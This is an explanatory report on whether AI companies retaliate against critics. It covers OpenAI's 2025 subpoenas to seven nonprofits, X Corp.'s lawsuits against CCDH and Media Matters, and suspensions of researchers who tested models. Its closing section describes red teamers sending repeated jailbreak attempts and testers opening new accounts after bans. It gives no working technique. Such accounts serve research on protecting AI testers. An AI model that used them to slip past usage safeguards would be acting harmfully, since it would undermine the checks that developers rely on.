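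Evidence of such a link would have been most useful for OpenAI's counterclaim that Musk was harassing it. But according to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, Gonzalez Rogers had postponed the counterclaims until after the first phase of the trial, which dealt with Musk's claims. OpenAI won that phase because Musk had sued too late, so the result did not depend on who funded its critics.

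## Were the subpoenas retaliation or ordinary litigation?

OpenAI's questions to the nonprofits about Elon Musk's money look like ordinary litigation, since the company was defending a lawsuit he had brought. Its demand for everything Encode had on SB 53 had little to do with Musk and was probably retaliatory. Several other requests could be either. No judge is known to have ruled on any of OpenAI's requests.

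### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas in two statements on X in October 2025, which thezvi reprints. He said Musk was trying to damage OpenAI "for his own financial benefit". Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and had already tried to buy OpenAI.

In counterclaims that the judge allowed to proceed that August, OpenAI accused Musk of harassing the company and trying to undermine its ability to raise money, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, that could have been further evidence of harassment, and OpenAI could hardly expect him to disclose it voluntarily.

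Kwon said Encode had invited questions by filing its amicus brief. He found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and he said the group had not fully disclosed its funding. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that he wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had a commercial interest opposed to OpenAI's. It was plausible that a competitor might join the campaign, since Meta had urged California's attorney general in December 2024 to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

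Of the groups it subpoenaed, OpenAI had the best grounds for suspecting Musk's influence over the Future of Life Institute. Musk had given the institute at least $10 million, the last of it in 2021, and the institute criticised the restructuring that he was suing to stop. Those donations don't show that he was directing its work in 2025, but OpenAI's lawyers would have been careless not to ask about them.

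Critics objected most to the breadth of the requests. Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language, which lawyers expect to narrow later. He thought people were focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that showed what OpenAI wanted. He added that a subpoena carries no accusation or penalty, and that a group without relevant documents could say so. He also described the deputy's visit to Calvin's door as routine.

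Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that OpenAI could have been much harsher by making Calvin answer its lawyers' questions under oath for a full day, as well as produce documents. Seilie took this restraint as a sign that the company was sincerely looking for a link to Musk, even if it was wrong to suspect one. His argument has some force, but a day of questioning would also have taken up a day of OpenAI's own lawyers' time, while a long document request takes little work to send and can be very expensive to answer.

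Kwon could also have pointed out that both sides were aggressive with other people in this lawsuit. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running list of reports on the case, gives two examples from autumn 2025. Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a magistrate judge let them use FedEx. OpenAI tried to withhold its planning documents on the restructuring from Musk, and the magistrate judge ordered it to produce them. This makes an overbroad request to a nonprofit less surprising than it would be in a less contentious case.

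### The critics' replies

Encode's filing of a brief does not explain why OpenAI subpoenaed the other six groups, none of which is known to have taken part in the lawsuit. Michael Page, the former litigator, wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them. He added that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief too.

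The attorney general is a poor comparison, because nobody would suspect Musk of funding her, but the dates support Page. Encode filed its brief in December 2024, when Musk was asking for an early order to block the restructuring. The judge refused that order in March 2025. By August, when OpenAI served its subpoena on Encode, who had paid for the brief can hardly have mattered to the court.

In his second statement, Kwon gave a broader reason that covered the other groups. He wrote that several organisations had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. He described some of them as "suddenly newly formed" and named The Midas Project. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had said that he ran xAI badly enough to make OpenAI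 look "saintly in comparison". If so, the group was founded in about March 2024, before Musk's federal suit but close to an earlier one that he dropped. Kwon's suspicion was not absurd, but reading what the group had published about Musk should have weakened it.

Opposition to the restructuring was also poor evidence of a link to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring.

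Page observed that all the recipients he knew of had campaigned against the restructuring. That is equally consistent with retaliation and with OpenAI's explanation, because a search for critics funded by Musk would also involve questioning critics. Subpoenas to every prominent opponent would be stronger evidence of retaliation, but OpenAI apparently did not go that far. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* with The Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena when Field wrote about the dispute. Neither had Public Citizen, a consumer group whose co-president, Robert Weissman, called the subpoenas "100 percent intended to intimidate".

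The San Francisco Foundation and Ekō say they had given OpenAI assurances before it subpoenaed them. OpenAI was entitled to check those assurances, since a group secretly working for Musk would also deny it. But it could have asked each group for a short sworn statement about Musk, and it asked for much more. It had the least reason to suspect Ekō, which had called that year for Musk to lose his government post. Emma Ruby-Sachs, who runs Ekō, said OpenAI's reasoning was so ridiculous that "we have to assume this is just a tactic to scare us".

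The timing of the subpoenas is weak evidence of a retaliatory motive. OpenAI served Encode and The Midas Project at the busiest points of their campaigns over SB 53 and the restructuring, when a subpoena could do them the most harm. But the period for gathering evidence in the lawsuit closed by mid-October, so any subpoena that OpenAI's lawyers had put off until late in that period would have gone out in August or September, regardless of what the legislature was doing.

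OpenAI had an interest in SB 53 that was separate from Musk. While the bill was under negotiation, the company wrote to Governor Newsom's office, urging California to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. Either way, OpenAI wanted to change a bill that Encode was trying to pass, so Encode's messages to legislators would have been useful to the company apart from the lawsuit.

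### What outside experts made of it

Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field it was "really hard" to see how any Musk funding of nonprofits to attack OpenAI would matter to the lawsuit, especially when the suspected links were so speculative. He thought Kwon's approach might suit a fight between giants such as X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have offered to pay the nonprofits' legal fees if it had wanted to show good faith.

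Page, who was at least as critical of OpenAI, disagreed with him on relevance. Page accepted that the counterclaims gave the company a right to evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, if its requests were narrow and well-founded. He is probably right about that, because the judge had let the counterclaims go ahead. But he thought the actual requests were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either way they made it more burdensome to criticize OpenAI.

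Timothy Lee, a journalist, called OpenAI's tactic scorched earth and wrote that in 20 years of covering cases like this, he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was "extremely hyperbolic" to call the tactic scorched earth. Lee also suggested that OpenAI may have acted less deliberately, by hiring lawyers who are always maximally aggressive and then failing to supervise them.

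If Lee's suggestion is right, the subpoenas could have gone out without anyone at OpenAI intending to punish a critic. Companies do have outside lawyers draft subpoenas, and a chief strategy officer would not normally check each request. However, Kwon defended the requests after reading them. Thezvi reasonably points out that Kwon could have said the lawyers had overstepped, but didn't. Defending the requests doesn't prove that Kwon would have made them himself, since executives often stand by their lawyers in public during a case.

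Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, described a wider purpose than Kwon did. She said the main goal was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", The Decoder reported. The San Francisco Standard had published her remarks in September, before Calvin's post, so OpenAI did not invent this reason to answer the outcry. But this purpose is hard to connect to a lawsuit against Musk, because OpenAI's counterclaims were about his conduct and gave the company no obvious right to know whether investors in other competitors were supporting its critics.

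### What a subpoena can demand

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits evidence-gathering in a federal lawsuit to information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost. Musk was seeking $134 billion, which would justify a good deal of searching by a company like Meta, but less by a one-person nonprofit whose connection with Musk was a guess.

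Rule 45, which governs subpoenas, requires the lawyer who sends one to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient. A court can make a lawyer or client who ignores this duty pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. A judge who enforces a request over a nonparty's objection must also protect the nonparty from significant expense. But a judge reviews a subpoena only if someone brings the dispute to court. If the recipient gives in, or objects and the sender doesn't respond, no court rules on whether the request was proper.

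Nonparties often argue that whoever subpoenaed them should seek the information elsewhere first. People suing OpenAI in another case subpoenaed Benjamin Mann, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Anthropic, to question him under oath. In *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), his lawyers argued that he had no unique information, that the plaintiffs had not tried to get what they wanted from OpenAI, and that his personal responsibilities would make a deposition an undue burden. Meta likewise told the judge in Musk's case that OpenAI should get documents about the bid from Musk and xAI, as Malay Mail (2025) reported.

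The argument is strong against a request for documents about OpenAI's own governance, but weaker against a question about secret donations, because Musk might not have been candid about them.

The First Amendment gives political groups a further defence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), Alabama had obtained a court order for the names and addresses of the civil rights group's members in the state. Members whose names had become public earlier had lost their jobs and received threats. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the group could keep its list private, because forced disclosure would deter people from joining.

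The federal appeals court that covers California applied this principle to a dispute between private litigants in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Couples challenging the state's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. The court used a test with two steps:

1. The group must show that disclosure would probably discourage people from associating with it, for example through harassment or lost members.
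2. The side that wants the information must then show that it is highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information is not available elsewhere.

"Highly relevant" is a stricter standard than the one in Rule 26. Johnston could have met the first step with evidence that his sources depended on confidentiality. At the second step, OpenAI would have struggled to show that everything about its governance was highly relevant. But *Perry* protects only messages within the core group that plans a campaign. It would have protected Encode's internal messages about its SB 53 strategy, but probably not a text from Calvin to a legislator.

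The Supreme Court strengthened protection for donors' privacy in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to report their major donors to the state attorney general, who was supposed to keep the names confidential. The Court struck down the requirement because the state had collected far more names than it needed to investigate fraud. The case was about a rule for all charities, and a judge might see a single subpoena differently. Still, the decision would have helped a nonprofit that refused to list every donor when the only question was whether one man had given money.

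Thezvi, who calls his own legal analysis amateur, thinks these cases also rule out the request about Encode's dealings with Musk, Meta and the Future of Life Institute. That seems too strong for the part about Musk, since evidence that he helped direct Encode's work could have been highly relevant to a claim that he was harassing OpenAI.

**Abuse of process** is a tort, a wrong that the victim can sue over. It consists of using a legal procedure mainly for a purpose it was not designed to serve. In *Board of Education v. Farmingdale Classroom Teachers Association* (1975), New York's highest court let a school district sue a union that had subpoenaed 87 teachers for the same day and refused to stagger their appearances. The district had needed to hire dozens of substitutes. Ill will is not enough for a claim if the sender also uses the procedure for its proper purpose, so OpenAI could have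 answered that it really wanted to know about Musk. California law also protects most steps in a lawsuit from later tort claims. None of the seven nonprofits is known to have sued for abuse of process.

A lawyer with no intent to retaliate can write an improper subpoena by carelessly asking for too much. A company can also retaliate with a lawful subpoena, by sending acceptable questions to make a critic bear the cost of answering them.

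### The August orders

On 29 July 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers briefly criticised both Musk and OpenAI in an order that threw out some of OpenAI's defences. Law360 used the word "over-litigated" in its headline about the order.

Calvin and others cite a judge's August criticism. The court had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company and his past plans for it. Field quotes the judge as saying the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

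Musk's lawyers said in late August that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, according to Malay Mail. OpenAI asked the judge to reject that claim. Later that week, the magistrate judge ordered that evidence about the bid, and about any part Meta or Mark Zuckerberg had played in it, "must wait", as Koenig put it. Fortune (2026) later noted that court filings indicated neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed a letter of intent or made a bid.

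The bid came up again by accident at the trial in April 2026. Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

Neither August ruling, as reported, mentions the nonprofits. Calvin wrote that the magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in gathering evidence more broadly, which is a fair if forceful description. Thezvi goes too far when he tells Kwon that the judge admonished OpenAI for how far its requests went beyond finding out whether competitors were working with Encode. The judge, who was neutral and knew the case, thought OpenAI was overreaching on another subject. That makes overreach towards the nonprofits more plausible, but it also suggests that small critics were not the only ones OpenAI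 treated this way.

Law360's summaries of the case from May to October 2025 include no order about the nonprofits either. That would be expected if OpenAI did not challenge their objections and none of them asked a judge to cancel a subpoena. A dispute over a nonparty's documents also normally starts in the federal court where the documents are due, so a ruling on Johnston's subpoena could have come from a court in Oklahoma, but none has been reported.

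### Grading the requests

To tell retaliation from ordinary litigation, we can ask whether a lawyer who cared only about Musk's conduct would have requested the same documents. This is a better test than asking whether OpenAI would have subpoenaed these groups if they had never criticised it. It would not have, but that would be true even if the company had only wanted to catch Musk paying for criticism. The table compares the nine requests that OpenAI sent to Encode with what such a lawyer would have requested.

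| Request | Would a lawyer interested only in Musk have made it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 8: Musk's role in Encode's founding, funding and open letter | Yes | Ordinary conduct |
| 2, 3: Encode's dealings with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute | Yes for Musk and Meta, doubtful for the institute | Ordinary conduct, but ambiguous for the institute |
| 5: All funders | Perhaps, to find money that reached Encode through others | Ambiguous |
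| 6: Everything on OpenAI's governance | Only a small part of it | Ambiguous |
| 7: Everything on SB 53 | Only the part about Musk | Probable retaliation, apart from the part about Musk |
| 9: Bids for OpenAI | Yes | Ordinary conduct |

The requests about Musk's involvement and money were ordinary, even though OpenAI had little evidence for its suspicions, because lawyers often use subpoenas to test suspicions. The questions about Meta and the bid were also reasonable when OpenAI served Encode in early August, before the magistrate judge put those subjects on hold.

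The second and third requests are harder to defend where they name the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI could argue that Musk might have worked through a group he had once funded, but its lawyers could have asked only for messages that concerned him.

The demand for all funders is probably the one a court would have narrowed most readily, but it isn't necessarily the best evidence of retaliation. Donors can hide by giving through an intermediary, so asking only about Musk might have missed his money. OpenAI could have protected other donors by asking only about large gifts or by letting only its outside lawyers see the names. O'Leary's interest in investors in other competitors points to a motive beyond the lawsuit, though not clearly to a wish to punish anyone.

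The request about OpenAI's governance has a similar problem. Governance was the subject of Musk's lawsuit, and litigators often ask for everything related to a case. But OpenAI would have learned more about its opponents than about itself from Encode's files. The request may have been lazy work by a busy law firm, and without OpenAI's emails, that explanation is about as likely as retaliation.

The innocent explanation is less convincing for the request about SB 53. The bill's possible effect on OpenAI had no bearing on whether Musk was harassing the company, or on whether the company had broken its promises to him. Kwon's point about standard language can explain why the lawyers wrote "all documents", but not why they chose the bill as a subject, or why their next request asked only about Musk's role in the open letter. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was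 funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. The company itself was therefore interested in the campaign for the bill, so the request was probably more than its lawyers' drafting habit.

OpenAI may have wanted to learn about its opponents' lobbying more than it wanted to hurt them. That would still be retaliation, since OpenAI would have burdened Encode because of its advocacy. The grade is only narrowly "probable", however, because OpenAI did not ask Johnston about SB 53 and did not go to court when Encode refused to hand anything over. An aggressive law firm could also have asked about the bill because it was Encode's most visible work.

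OpenAI's requests to LASST about two other bills are more ambiguous. AB 501 might have stopped the conversion that Musk was suing to stop, so asking who was behind the bill had some connection to the case. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, which gives that request a weak link to him as well. SB 1047 had already failed, so OpenAI could not have been trying to influence its passage, but it could still have learned from LASST's files who OpenAI's opponents were.

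## Have AI companies used other lawsuits or complaints against critics?

Besides subpoenaing nonprofits, OpenAI reported one of them to a California regulator. X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social network, has sued two groups that published critical reports about the site, and a federal judge wrote that it brought the first suit as a punishment. But X was a social-media company when it sued and did not join xAI until 2025, so its lawsuits are better evidence of how Musk treats critics than of how AI laboratories treat them.

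### X Corp. and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that publishes free reports on what people post on social media. In February 2023, a few months after Musk bought Twitter, it estimated that ten accounts he had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. Its researchers scraped the accounts' posts, meaning they copied them from the site with an automated tool. According to X (formerly Twitter), CCDH also got data from Brandwatch, an analytics firm, using another nonprofit's login.

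X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH on 31 July 2023. It claimed that CCDH had violated a federal anti-hacking law and the ban on scraping in X's terms of service, and had caused Brandwatch to breach its contract with X. X said that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and it sought at least tens of millions of dollars. It also sued the group's unknown "supporters and funders", much as OpenAI later looked for hidden backers of its own critics. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to argue that CCDH had published something false.

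In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all the claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote on the first page. X's lawyers had told him it was about data security. He disbelieved them partly because the tens of millions of dollars in losses they claimed came entirely from advertisers reacting to what the Center published. X conceded at the hearing that it had alleged no such loss from scraping alone.

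Breyer also said X had sued "perhaps in order to dissuade others who might wish to engage in such criticism", in a passage quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*. Breyer refused to let X rewrite its contract claim because he was concerned that X wanted to make CCDH spend more time and money defending itself.

Goldman is scathing about Musk and welcomed the result, but he doubts the reasoning. Breyer held that when CCDH accepted the terms of service in 2019, it could not have foreseen that scraping would lose X so much advertising. Goldman replies that a contract normally binds people even when circumstances change. He thinks X's real difficulty was tracing the lost advertising to the scraping, and he wonders whether another judge would rule the same way on different facts.

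On appeal, X says its claims concern the "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and not the report, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 30 September 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of X, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The case is listed as awaiting a decision on *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a page kept by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that filed briefs on CCDH's side.

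The suit against CCDH counts as established retaliation because a court concluded that X brought it to punish criticism. That conclusion needs some caution because Judge Breyer had heard no witnesses and seen none of X's internal emails. He inferred the motive from X's complaint and its lawyers' arguments. X had also sued Bright Data, a commercial data collector, so it did not bring scraping claims only against critics. But CCDH had gathered only 9,615 public posts with the site's own search tool, and Breyer did not find it plausible that this had burdened X's systems. His reading of the motive could still be right even if the appeals court reverses him on contract law.

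The appeal also matters to people who test AI models, because developers' terms of service restrict what testers may do. If the Ninth Circuit accepts X's theory of damages, an AI company could try to make a tester who broke those terms pay for the customers it lost when the results came out.

### The suits against Media Matters

In November 2023, X sued Media Matters for America, a progressive nonprofit that monitors conservative media, after it reported that ads for well-known brands appeared next to neo-Nazi posts. Musk had threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and Judge Breyer cited this threat in a footnote as further evidence that X wanted to punish its critics.

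This time X did accuse its critic of publishing falsehoods, saying that Media Matters "knowingly and maliciously" manufactured images of advertisements beside extremist posts and passed them off as what ordinary users see, according to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*. If that is true, X has a legitimate grievance. Any lawsuit over a report is a response to that report, so a fairer test of retaliation is whether a company seeking only compensation would have sued in the same way.

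X sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore as well as Texas. X might answer that it lost advertisers abroad too, but each extra case also costs the defendant money. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars. A court had blocked the foreign suits, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it.

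Rulings in the Texas case have mostly favored X. Judge Reed O'Connor let it proceed in 2024, a decision that Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) attributed to bias. He also refused to move the case to California. An appeals court found in July 2025 that he had not analysed that request properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). He refused again two months later, according to Koenig's *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit* (2025).

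The dispute over evidence resembles the one between OpenAI and the nonprofits. In a separate appeal heard in February 2025, the Knight Institute argued that X was demanding sensitive information about Media Matters' associations and that its requests failed even the ordinary test of relevance and proportion. *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the Texas court ordered Media Matters in April 2026 to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process.

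X's demand is easier to defend than OpenAI's widest requests, because Media Matters is the defendant, its staff produced the images in dispute, and a judge has considered and granted the demand. Techdirt's charge of bias looks too simple, since O'Connor has also ruled against X. In July 2026, he ordered X to hand over deleted posts from the accounts in the reports. Media Matters thinks the posts could show that X knew, or should have known, what those accounts were publishing.

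The Media Matters suits are probably retaliation, though less clearly than the CCDH case. Musk's threat and the suits on three continents are hard to explain if X only wanted compensation. If X proves at trial that Media Matters faked its evidence, the Texas suit would look much more like an ordinary claim.

X has also sued companies that stopped advertising, accusing them of an organised boycott. Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme* reported that X dropped its claims against a trade group, the World Federation of Advertisers, in July 2026. A lower court threw out the case, and X is trying to revive its claims against Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). These companies were mainly customers who left, which suggests that X sues whoever it blames for lost revenue. That makes hatred of criticism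 a less likely motive, but a company that punishes a critic to protect its revenue is still retaliating.

### An owner or an industry?

Twitter's earlier owners did not sue CCDH over its March 2021 report, which named Brandwatch as its data source. X first complained about that report in 2023, under Musk. The change of owner is probably the main reason the company sued, though the earlier owners may never have learned whose login CCDH had used.

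Since 2025, X has pursued these cases as part of a group that develops AI, but they are about hate speech and advertising. They are therefore only weak evidence of what xAI would do to someone who criticised Grok. Devin Kim's claim that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns is more relevant, if he can prove it.

xAI has itself sued one of Grok's users. Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, covered the suit in July 2026. It concerns child sexual abuse material, and xAI was at the time facing lawsuits over Grok's ability to produce such images. Suing a user may help the company shift the blame, but the user was not a critic.

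The conduct of Musk's companies and OpenAI is not evidence of how Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or smaller developers treat critics. Threats are also harder to count than lawsuits. A lawyer's letter stays private unless someone publishes it, and a researcher who withdrew a paper after receiving one may not want to draw attention to it.

### OpenAI's complaint about CANI

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) supported a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. By the start of May 2025, OpenAI's lawyer had written to the group, noting that its arguments resembled Musk's and asking about links to him. CANI denied having any, according to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025).

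In July, OpenAI filed a complaint against the nonprofit CANI with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance and lobbying rules. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which relays a Politico report, quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as alleging "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act". OpenAI also accused CANI of hiding ties to Musk. It had already tried to subpoena CANI, before it tried to subpoena any of the other six nonprofits for which a date is known.

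OpenAI had reasonable grounds to complain. Lobbying laws exist partly to show the public who is paying for a campaign, and if a competitor had secretly paid for this one, voters and legislators had an interest in knowing. Unlike a subpoena, a complaint also has no effect unless the commission decides to investigate.

Critics of AI companies also file complaints. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election spending, filed a federal complaint against two super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Both belong to Leading the Future, the network that opposed Alex Bores. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the allegation that each had sent more than 90% of its spending through a Delaware corporation set up to hide who was really being paid. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.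 Few people would call the complaint retaliation, although the watchdog surely distrusted the groups it chose to file against.

The timing is less favourable to OpenAI. By 1 May, legislators had amended the bill, apparently removing the threat to the company's plans, so a complaint in July could do little to defeat the bill. After a letter and a subpoena, the complaint offered another way to find out who was funding CANI, and it could make the group pay for lawyers again.

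It is unclear whether the complaint was retaliatory. A finding that CANI had broken the law would strengthen OpenAI's explanation, though a company can report a real violation to hurt a critic. If CANI were cleared, OpenAI might still have filed the complaint in good faith. The best evidence of motive would be internal messages showing what OpenAI's executives hoped to gain.

### The Raine family's memorial service

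The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI then asked the family for a complete list of people who attended his memorial service, according to the legal news site Above the Law (2025), citing Tech Buzz. According to the Above the Law headline, the company also asked for pictures and videos.

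This is less comparable to the subpoenas because the Raines had sued OpenAI, while the nonprofits had made no claim against it. People who ask a court for damages have to accept questions about their claim, and a defendant in a wrongful-death case can reasonably look for witnesses. Adam's friends might know about his state of mind or other causes of his distress. OpenAI's lawyers would have had the same reason to ask for the list even if the Raines had never criticised the company in public.

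OpenAI's request is best graded as ordinary conduct, because wide and intrusive requests are common in litigation. Evidence that OpenAI demanded such lists only from families who had spoken to the press would change that grade. The request still seems needlessly harsh. OpenAI could have asked for the names of people who knew Adam well, and it is hard to see what pictures of mourners would add. Other bereaved parents may hesitate to sue if they expect such questions.

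### Spending against a lawmaker

Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million from a small number of wealthy AI investors, including leaders of OpenAI and the data company Palantir. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the group's aim as electing candidates who oppose AI regulation. By that standard, its campaign against Bores, who lost his congressional primary, was ordinary politics. He had no right to the seat, and he was asking voters for the power to write laws that the group's donors opposed. They would have had much the same reason to oppose a less outspoken candidate with the same plans.

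The donors treated Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, more lightly, though he had also backed AI regulation. They may have thought Bores would be the more effective regulator in Congress, or they may have wanted to make an example of him. Messages in which they discussed frightening other legislators into silence would support the second explanation. So would a campaign against Bores that continued after he had left politics, when he could no longer regulate anyone. An AI company that used its own power over him, for example by pressing a prospective employer not to hire him, would be retaliating in much the same way as one that punished a researcher.

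## Have researchers who tested models lost their accounts?

Yes, though most of the evidence concerns Midjourney, an image generator company. It shut out two people within about a day of their publicising its faults. Researchers have also reported suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but have released almost no details. Serious testing often breaks a model's terms of service, so a company can usually cite a broken rule. To judge whether a suspension was retaliation, we need to know whether the company objected to the tester's methods or to the published results.

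### Why testing looks like misuse

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, and anyone who breaks it also breaks the terms of service. A red teamer testing whether a model will write hate speech or help build a weapon types much the same prompts as a person who wants the hate speech or the weapon, and the company sees only the text.

Companies rely partly on software to find such requests. OpenAI has said it uses both human reviewers and automated systems, and that it may warn, suspend or ban the people it catches. Testers are easy to catch because they often send many versions of a forbidden request to learn how reliable the safeguards are.

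Losing an account can end a tester's research, because most AI companies show a model's answers only to the customer who asked for them. By contrast, anyone can use a search engine without an account, and outsiders can read public posts on social media.

### What researchers reported in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., March 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. Its 23 authors were mostly university researchers who had worked on testing models, but they included Reid Southen, a film artist whose own suspensions the paper cited.

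Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in any detail how they enforced their usage policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked a request, and those reasons were general. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Meta and Cohere did none of these things, although Meta let people download its Llama 2 model, so researchers could test it on their own computers without risking an account.

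Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They gave no names, dates, numbers or reasons for the suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, so readers can't tell whether those researchers had criticised the company beforehand or whether they got their accounts back.

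The 2024 paper argued for protecting testers, so its authors had a reason to stress the problem. But they also acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, which makes their claim about suspensions more credible. Some of them later made a stronger claim in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), writing that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The 2024 paper supports the part about terms, but Midjourney is the only company where it documents suspensions after such reports.

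There is better evidence that the risk of suspension changes what researchers do. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security testing, pointed the US Copyright Office to a study whose researchers said they had run only a small experiment because of limits on how many requests they could send and "account suspension risks upon repeated jailbreak attempts". (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards.) Longpre and colleagues heard similar things from other testers, some of whom chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may also fear hurting their chances of being hired by the companies they test. These accounts probably understate the deterrent effect, because they come from people who went ahead with testing.

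### Reid Southen and the film stills

Southen has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023, he noticed that the latest version of Midjourney could produce an image very similar to a still from *Joker*, and he posted it on X with several other examples. The same day, Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history, according to Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, who called this retaliation. Southen said Midjourney had also removed him from its group on Discord, a chat service, The Decoder reported. Customers could make images through that group, so his removal may simply have been part of losing the service.

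Marcus and Southen then spent two weeks on the experiments together. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* describes how they found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games. Some of their requests named a film, but many did not, and a single generic word was enough to produce images close to real film frames. An ordinary customer might therefore receive a near copy of a copyrighted image without meaning to. The pair concluded that Midjourney had almost certainly trained its model on copyrighted material, though they did not know whether it had licences. They got similar results from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator.

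Southen had to open new accounts to finish the work. Midjourney banned him again after he reported further results, and kept his subscription fees each time. IEEE Spectrum, the engineering magazine that published the article in January 2024, counts three bans in its summary, but the main text can be read as describing four. Longpre and colleagues wrote that such suspensions cost hundreds of dollars and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account.

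Midjourney apparently also changed its terms just before Christmas. The new terms prohibited customers from using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". Those who did could face legal action or a permanent ban. In another clause, Midjourney warned that if customers knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

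Marcus and Southen thought the change might discourage or even rule out red teaming. Midjourney also had an ordinary reason for it, since artists were already suing the company and film studios might follow. But the new wording made no exception for research, so it could cover a researcher who wanted to show how easily the model would draw Darth Vader as well as a customer who wanted a free picture of him.

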